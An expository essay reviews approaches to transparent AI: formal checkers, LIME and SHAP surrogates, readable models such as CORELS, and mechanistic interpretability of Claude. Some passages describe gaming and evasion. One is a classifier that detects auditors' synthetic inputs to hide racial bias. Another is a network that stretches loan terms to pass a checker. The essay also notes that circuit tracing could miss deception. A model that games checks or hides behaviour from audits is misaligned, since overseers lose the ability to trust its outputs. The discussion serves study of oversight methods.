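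In AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a deduction engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until it finds a proof or runs out of new conclusions. If it runs out, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw. The system solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads of 2000 to 2024. The deductions are transparent, although it is unclear why the language model suggests a particular point or line. A bad suggestion can only waste time, because the engine still has to prove the result using the rules of geometry.

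The same company's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, though it needed up to three days. Its neural network learned by attempting millions of problems and receiving a reward when Lean accepted a proof. Lean thus works as a transparent checker in both training and use, which is the role Kalmykov and Kalmykov have in mind for XXAI, but it does so without a cellular automaton.

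A formal check applies only to the statement as written in formal language. In January 2026, the language model GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's theorem prover Aristotle produced a Lean proof that resolved problem 728 on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The original wording was loose, so contributors to the site had to reconstruct what he had probably meant. Lean could confirm that the proof established the reconstructed statement, but not that this statement matched Erdős's question.

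Outside mathematics, this translation is the weakest part. In August 2025, Amazon released Automated Reasoning checks, a service that lets companies test a chatbot's answers against their own policies. A language model translates the policy document into logical rules and each answer into logical claims. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, then looks for contradictions. Amazon advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy.

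Suppose a bank's policy limits loan repayments to 35% of income, and 450 of the 1,700 euros the woman spends each month goes toward an earlier loan. With the new loan, she would repay 950 a month, about 40% of her take-home pay of 2,400, so the solver would reject a chatbot's promise of approval. But if the policy refers to income before tax, and she earns 3,000 before tax, the share is about 32% and she qualifies. The solver's logic is correct and open to inspection in both cases, but the outcome depends on how a language model interpreted the word "income". Kalmykov and Kalmykov rightly include imprecise terms as the second barrier on their list.

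### A checker need not match the network

The best reply for XXAI is that a transparent system can check a neural network without being as capable as the network. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish would beat any person, but a child who knows the rules can catch an illegal move. Kalmykov and colleagues expect transparent and opaque methods to complement each other in hybrid systems, which is a more plausible future for XXAI than replacing neural networks.

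It also makes the loan example easier. The checker wouldn't have to predict who will default. It could refuse any loan whose repayments exceed what the applicant has left each month, and it could resubmit an application with only the applicant's sex changed to see whether the answer stays the same. The second test treats the network as a black box and still detects a real fault. (If a few explicit rules were enough to make the decision as well, the bank could do without the network, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for many high-stakes decisions.)

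However, these checks cover much less than "reliability, security and ethics". If a network estimates an 8% chance of default, no rule about budgets can show whether 8% is right. To find out, the lender has to compare many such estimates with what borrowers later did. A checker can enforce an ethical rule only after someone has stated it precisely, and people disagree about which fairness rules a lender should follow.

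Another risk of using a checker during training is that the network learns to satisfy the rule as written. Under the 35% limit on take-home pay, the woman can afford a new repayment of at most 390 euros a month. A network rewarded for approvals that pass the check could learn to spread her loan over more years until the repayment falls from 500 euros to 390. The loan would then pass the check, but she would pay more interest in total. Lean is much harder to exploit in this way, because its users want only a valid proof of the right statement.

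This reply does not require the checker to be a cellular automaton. For loans, a short list of rules or a solver would be simpler. An automaton would be more useful where the outcome depends on many local interactions, as in a meadow. For example, a neural network could propose a mowing schedule, and the automaton could show whether the grass would recover in time or die out. Kalmykov and Kalmykov already have most of the model needed for such a test. It would be the first demonstration of XXAI checking a network's decision.

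## Readable models as imitations of opaque predictors or replacements for them

A checker can reject a neural network's decision without showing how the network reached it. Researchers have tried to make such decisions understandable in two ways. Some fit a surrogate model, a readable model that imitates the opaque one, and present it as an explanation. Others replace the opaque model with a predictor that is readable by design, so that people can follow the calculation that produces the decision. In this section, "white box" means only that a model is readable.

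### LIME

The best-known surrogate method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one prediction at a time. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME treats the predictor as a black box and so works with any predictor. To explain the output for an input x, a computer takes these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of x, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
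2. Run each copy z through the opaque model and record the output f(z).
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, using only a few features.

The last step looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of features at K. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they picked them with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted the weights by least squares.

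Suppose a spam filter gives the message "free money" a score of 0.9, either word alone 0.2, and an empty message 0.1. Let the full message have a weight of 1, each one-word version 0.5 and the empty one 0.25. The best linear fit is

score ≈ −0.17 + 0.5·(free) + 0.5·(money)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. LIME therefore credits each word with 0.5. The sum hides the fact that the two words matter mostly in combination.

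*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. It uses Shapley values, from game theory, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Adding "free" to an empty message raises the score by 0.1, and adding it to "money" raises the score by 0.7, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The values for the two words sum to 0.8, the full difference between 0.9 and 0.1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP, one version of SHAP, is the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. The choice of weights alone accounts for the difference between LIME's 0.5 and SHAP's 0.4, and neither figure is a mistake.

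LIME can expose real faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An engineer can check this finding without trusting the surrogate by deleting the word and seeing whether the classifier's output changes.

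### The same idea as Wiener's, with a different aim

LIME works much like Wiener's procedure. In both, someone feeds random inputs to an unknown device, records the outputs, and finds the combination of known parts that fits them with the smallest squared error. But Wiener wanted to imitate the device for every input, so his bank of parts included non-linear ones and could grow as large as necessary. LIME uses a few linear terms, which can only imitate the device near one input.

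More importantly, Wiener needed only his white box's output, whereas people read LIME's coefficients as the reasons for a decision.

Wiener's cubing box, f(x) = x³, shows how much those coefficients can depend on the test inputs. To explain its output at x = 0, we can fit a line to Gaussian samples around 0. If the samples have standard deviation s, the best-fitting line has slope 3s², by the calculation used for Wiener's imitation. The slope is therefore 3 when s = 1 and 0.03 when s = 0.1, while the true slope at 0 is 0. A slope of 3 is a reasonable summary of the function between about −1 and 1, but a user who sees only the number can't tell that it describes such a wide range.

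In LIME, the range depends on the weights as well as the samples. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) gives the default width as 0.75√M, where M is the number of features. If σ has this value in the formula above and the samples have a standard deviation of 1, adding nine irrelevant features to x raises the slope for the cubing box from 0.66 to 2.2, which more than triples the apparent importance of x.

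A narrower neighbourhood brings the slope closer to 0 but leaves most of the samples with little weight. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 Gaussian samples and a width of 0.1. If such samples had a standard deviation of 1 and there were only one feature, about 32 of the 200 would fall within 0.2 of x, and the rest would each have less than 2% of the full weight. With ten features, hardly any sample would be close to x in all of them.

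Many of the samples are also unlike anything in the real data. Altering features separately can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores how features depend on one another, and that the model may behave differently on such samples than on real cases.

### Biased classifiers with innocent explanations

Slack and colleagues turned this weakness into an attack. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased classifier and has to let a regulator test it with LIME or SHAP. The company trains a second program to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that these methods generate. It then sells a combined classifier:

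e(x) = the biased classifier's output, if x looks real
e(x) = a harmless classifier's output, otherwise

The regulator's explanation is based largely on artificial records and so describes the harmless classifier.

They tried this on three datasets, covering 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased classifiers based their decisions only on race in the first two datasets and only on gender in the third. The harmless ones used an unrelated feature. The attack made LIME rank the unrelated feature first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0. The combined classifier still made the same decisions as the biased one on all the real test cases.

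SHAP was harder to fool. With one unrelated feature, the attack removed race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases. With two, it succeeded in only 67% and 71% of cases on the datasets where the researchers tried it. The combined classifiers also agreed with the biased ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so the attack worked partly by making the classifiers discriminate less.

The experiment shows that an innocent explanation is poor evidence of fairness when the seller has a reason to cheat, but not that LIME misleads about models whose makers have nothing to hide. The resubmission test from the loan example would probably have caught these classifiers, because a real record with only the race changed usually still looks real and so goes to the biased model.

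One proposed defence, *SHLIME* (2025), multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. But if an attack has reduced the LIME value for race to zero, the basic product is also zero, even if race still has the largest SHAP value.

### How faithful the explanations are

Without an attacker, the difficulty is telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one. A plausible explanation looks reasonable to a reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes a common faithfulness test for text models, which masks the words an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. In the spam example, masking either word lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, so both should rank high.

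In recent results, the quality of explanations varies a lot with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored SHAP and LIME across groups of models with similar accuracy, using a rank correlation that is about 0 for random explanations. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. These explanations are better than chance, but a ranking on the wine data is a weak guide to what the models used.

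Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a stricter test. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. Selbæk and Hammer add up the effects that an explanation gives for each feature and compare the total with the model's output on new data. Across 13 real and 9 synthetic datasets, the best method depended on whether the features were related. SHAP did best on real data with related features. With unrelated features, it did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies.

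Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged some explanations and found that the damaged versions did better than the originals on some widely used quality scores, so a good score doesn't prove that an explanation is good. Their own test is also limited because it only adds up separate effects. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, both partial dependence plots are flat, and nobody can rebuild any of the output from them.

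Other recent work concerns stability and fit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of grouping ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins before they reach a fixed model. The importance rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation above 0.979. This is reassuring, although a stable ranking can still be misleading. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that a non-linear surrogate imitates opaque models more closely than LIME does on diabetes and wine data, though the closer fit helps only if people can still read the surrogate.

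### Rudin's argument for replacement

Cynthia Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should not depend on such explanations at all. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that explanations "must be wrong". If a readable surrogate agreed with the opaque model on every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the original. If it agrees on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell whether it is wrong about them.

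Two models can also agree on their outputs while using different features, just as circuits A and B have identical outputs and different insides. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race where COMPAS uses the other two. Her reply doesn't show that COMPAS treats groups equally, which people can check from its outputs alone.

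Some of Rudin's objections are more practical. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin also says COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it.

Rudin extends the argument to troubleshooting, where she says engineers end up with two models to fix. This is less convincing, because an engineer can use LIME to form a suspicion, as with the newsgroup headers, and then test it on the model itself, which a defendant usually cannot do.

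### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's main example of a replacement is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

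The CORELS algorithm found this list in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions in the training data plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least half a percentage point. CORELS can prove that no other list built from the same conditions does better on this measure.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a mean accuracy on new cases of 66.5% for CORELS and 66.0% for COMPAS. The standard deviations were nearly 2 percentage points, so the two methods are tied. Accuracy was low for both, with about a third of cases wrong.

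The comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that, judging by its documentation, it would be readable if the company published it. To support the case against complexity, she cites other studies in which readable models predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

People can easily find things to object to in a readable model. The CORELS list, for example, predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. Readability doesn't make the predictions fair, however. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predict re-arrest much more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

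### The asthma rule

A well-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules had produced one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma.

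Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned this pattern too. They could have corrected it, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler and more readable method.

Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with an additive model:

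log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

A doctor can look at each f as a curve, such as risk against age. About 10% of the patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. A body temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the log-odds, which raises a patient's risk from 10% to 23% if everything else is average.

The model had 56 terms, and one again showed asthma lowering the risk. Doctors could delete or redraw this term. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. In the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain too. Nobody noticed in the 1990s because the readable program had no rule about it. A readable model trained on the same data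 is therefore an unreliable guide to an opaque model's faults.

Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. They also tested the method on readmission to hospital within 30 days:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
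| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, but a doctor could still list the terms that contributed most to one patient's risk. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough.

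### Does readability cost accuracy?

Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, which creates a tension between accuracy and readability. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between the two. She argues that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a readable one. Her argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

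Most of the evidence concerns tabular data, where each column has a definite meaning, such as age or income. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for readable models. It used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. An additive model had an AUC of 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best of nine alternatives, a large pretrained neural network. The additive model scored about 88,000 people in 0.1 seconds, and the network took 19 minutes.

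The choice of features affected performance far more than the choice of model. Removing two features that people usually acquire after a heart problem, such as a previous diagnosis of heart disease, reduced every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best and worst models.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the additive model's readability to study a sex bias. With a single threshold, the model detected 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other features carry some of the same information. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to 1 point. But separate thresholds for men and women did almost as well in an opaque model, so readability was more useful for understanding the bias than for removing it.

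Other comparisons are less favourable to readable models. The leading entries in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, are all neural networks or large collections of decision trees. However, its main ranking is based on how often one model beats another, so a model can rank highly even if most of its wins are by tiny margins. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable that outperformed simpler readable models on nearly all of its datasets. On two of them it only equalled the opaque models, so the simpler readable models must have done worse than the opaque ones. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) likewise reports that a network with a readable additive structure performs about as well as its opaque counterpart.

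The choice among readable models matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, boosted additive models and symbolic regression were usually best. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did little to help choose one. The comparison didn't include opaque models, so it can't settle the dispute about the trade-off.

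For tabular data, readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones but sometimes less accurate, and the only way to find out is to try both. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would ban the opaque model if a readable one performs equally well.

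### Images and language

Readable models still fall far behind on images and language, where the leading systems are neural networks with billions of parameters. One reason is that individual inputs have no fixed meaning. The same pixel can be part of a cat's ear in one photograph and part of a sofa in the next, so a curve plotting the prediction against that pixel's value would be useless.

A word has more meaning than a pixel, but that meaning depends on the neighbouring words. Suppose an additive model scores film reviews by giving each word a number. It can't rate both "good" above "bad" and "not bad" above "not good", because the first requires a higher number for "good" and the second requires a higher number for "bad". Adding terms for pairs of words would solve this, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and longer phrases would need still more terms.

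Rudin describes a partial solution for images. Her colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they are based on. People can read the final sum, which is the real calculation rather than an imitation of it. But the network still computes each similarity in layers they can't follow, so they can see that it matched two throats without knowing what made them similar.

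### Readable predictors are still phenomenological

A readable predictor need not represent the mechanism behind what it predicts, as the rainfall formula showed. The three rules for re-arrest contain nothing about why people commit crimes. If a court erased two offences from someone's record, the prediction could change from arrest to no arrest, but the person would be no less likely to offend. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so two people who behave the same way can have different numbers of prior offences because one lives on a street with more officers.

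Caruana and colleagues say that their model "is not causal" and leave it to experts to work out the causes. The asthma term, for example, was correct as a prediction about patients who receive the usual care. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have taken away the intensive care that made the prediction true.

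## Finding the mechanism inside a neural network

A neural network can be a black box even to someone who can read every parameter in it, because that person may still not know how the parameters produce the output.

In a very small network, access is enough. This one takes two inputs, each 0 or 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

The neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are 1, and h₂ is above zero only if both are. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called XOR (exclusive or).

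A large language model does similar arithmetic with billions of parameters, and nobody decided what each one is for. Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025) quotes the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg, who compares developing a model to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can plant, water and weed without knowing how a tomato plant works.

Outsiders often can't inspect a model's internals at all. Anthropic, for example, doesn't publish the parameters of its Claude models, so to the public Claude is also a black box in the older engineering sense. Anthropic's own researchers can inspect everything, but when the company released tools for studying other models, it acknowledged that understanding of AI's inner workings lags far behind progress in its capabilities.

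Mechanistic interpretability is research into the parts and steps by which a trained neural network computes its output. Its explanations are mechanistic models in Kaplan and Craver's sense if their elements match those of the mechanism, which here is the network's own computation rather than whatever the network makes predictions about.

### From activations to a tested explanation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that could come next. Claude is a transformer, a network with two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at each position. Researchers can study how such a model reached an output in four steps:

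1. Record the activations, which are the values inside the network as it processes the text.
2. Decompose the activations into features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, such as Texas.
3. Trace how strongly each feature affects later features and the output.
4. Change some features in the original network and check whether everything else responds as predicted.

Researchers look for features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose it has two numbers to store three concepts. It can use (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. As long as only one concept occurs at a time, later layers can distinguish them. But the first number changes for all three concepts, so it doesn't stand for any one of them.

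To separate the concepts, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the MLP layers with a much larger number of features, and its training minimises

Σ (ŷ − y)² + a penalty for active features

where y is the output of the original MLP layers and ŷ is the imitation. The penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text that activate it.

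To trace how features affect one another, Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one. The input to a feature is then a sum in which each earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a weight. For example, if a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2. A diagram of all these contributions is called an attribution graph. Even a short text can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the less important ones, and people group features with related meanings.

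The transcoder is a surrogate model, so it could reach the same outputs as Claude by different means. However, it imitates Claude's internal layers as well as the final output, whereas LIME imitates only a model's output. The fourth step also tests the explanation on the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. The output would be the same either way, so it doesn't show which method the model used.

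The attribution graph contained both routes. On one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". There were also direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues then changed groups of features inside Claude itself:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model outputs other state capitals |
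| Suppress the features for the word "capital" | Features that promote capital cities weaken, but Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the features that promote capital cities | The model outputs something that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | The model outputs "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The last result is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not lead to Sacramento. They had also chosen their labels and groups before measuring the effects. The experiment distinguished two structures that gave the same output, as the voltmeter across the capacitor did for circuits A and B.

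### What the tracing leaves out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The most important omission is attention. Since the method holds attention patterns fixed, an attribution graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced Claude's answer, B, to a feature active on the text after "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers describe graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases of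 this kind.

The transcoder also misses part of what the MLP layers do, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers add the missing part to the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. When they gave Claude a request in scrambled capitals for malicious software, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace why Claude refused.

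With the error nodes included, the imitation gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt. The researchers build in this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the mechanism is right. A harder test is to run the transcoder without the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a smaller, 18-layer model, and the imitation's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

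They also compared how the original and the corrected imitation responded to the same internal changes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1), but the differences grew with each further layer. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude uses Texas as an intermediate step, but weaker evidence for the finer connections in the graph.

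The label given to a feature can also be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for refusing a request, for example, can't be tested as completely, because nobody can list every text about refusal.

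For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn that a safety audit using their method would be quite likely to miss something important. Finding no sign of deception would be only modest evidence that there was none. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have published replications and extensions of the method.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

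Better tools could reduce these errors, but more than one explanation might still pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the standards researchers use. They studied networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They tested two ways of explaining it. One first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is deleted, and then works out which logical operation each neuron performs. The search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

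The other way starts with a possible algorithm and looks for neurons whose values match its intermediate steps. A match counts as perfect if changing those neurons always has the same effect as changing the corresponding step. A search using only two algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

A slightly larger version of the network at the start of this section shows how two circuits can both be perfect. Add two neurons:

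h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₄ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄

and count any output above ½ as a yes. The output is now 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Delete h₃ and h₄, and the rest still answers correctly, by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both. Delete h₁ and h₂ instead, and the rest also answers correctly, by checking whether one input is larger than the other. Each circuit seems to explain the network by itself.

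The conflict here is easy to resolve because the network uses both methods at once, much as Claude has both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A researcher could find this out by deleting one circuit and seeing that the network still works. A part that is sufficient for the behaviour may therefore not be the whole explanation.

Different labels for the same neurons are harder to deal with. A neuron that counts the inputs can have the value 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher draws the line between 0 and 1, the neuron computes OR, and if the line is between 1 and 2, it computes AND. When two neurons hold this count, either can be labelled OR and the other AND, and the later steps of an XOR calculation can fit both versions. Some of this ambiguity comes from describing everything as logic gates, since "it counts the inputs" is more accurate than either label.

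Circuits A and B were indistinguishable because observers could not look inside them. Méloux and colleagues could read every weight and activation but still found multiple explanations, because the standards for a good explanation were too loose to rule out all but one.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. But the number fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to four. This gives some hope that the problem is less severe in language models, which do many things with the same parameters. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation can match it unusually easily.

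Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits. They take this as a sign that the problem persists in larger networks, but the part they could search was again tiny, with three neurons per layer.

They consider several replies. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. Someone who wants only one explanation could choose the simplest, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They prefer stricter standards, under which an explanation would have to cover all of the network's internal states and justify anything it left out. They accept that their results may not carry over to large language models, but they want a reason to think the problem would go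 away.

The pragmatic reply works well for modest claims. Many detailed accounts of the Dallas example could include a Texas step, and the Sacramento result supports all of them. If researchers claim only that Claude uses a representation of Texas, they don't need to know which account is right. They would need much more evidence to claim that they had found the exact algorithm.

### Networks designed to be easier to read

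Another approach is to change the network so that there is less to untangle. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, derived the layers of an image-processing transformer, called CRATE, from a mathematical objective. Roughly, each layer should increase

R − R_c − λ·S

Here R is the number of bits needed to encode the network's representations of an image, R_c is the number needed when the code uses a few learned groups of directions, S is the number of non-zero entries, and λ sets the balance. In each layer, the attention part takes a step that reduces R_c, and the part that replaces the MLP takes a step that reduces S.

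A simpler example is finding the square root of 2 by starting with x = 1 and repeatedly replacing x with the average of x and 2/x, which gives 1.5, 1.4167 and then 1.4142. An engineer could build a device that performs one of these steps in each layer, and would know what every layer was for. Yu and colleagues report that CRATE's layers compress and simplify the representations as intended, and that its performance was very close to that of a standard image transformer.

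"White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction" calls the CRATE architecture "mathematically fully interpretable". CRATE is a white box in something like Wiener's sense, because it follows a definite structural plan. The derivation explains why each layer has a compression step, but training still sets the parameters, so the derivation doesn't explain why the network labels a particular photograph a cat.

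Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead removed most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to follow.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. When sparse and ordinary dense models predicted code equally well, as measured by training loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, since deleting one badly damaged the model's performance on its task.

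One task is to end quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that began it, single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model outputs. People can follow the whole circuit without a surrogate model.

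A more complicated circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It gives each opening bracket a positive value, averages this value over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the circuit can distinguish them. But in a text of 40 tokens, a nested list has an average of only 0.05, so the model is likely to wrongly close it with one bracket.

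Gao and colleagues found that the real model did fail on long lists, and that dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. They also made the sparse model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list. These results are strong because the researchers used the mechanism they had found to predict mistakes on new inputs.

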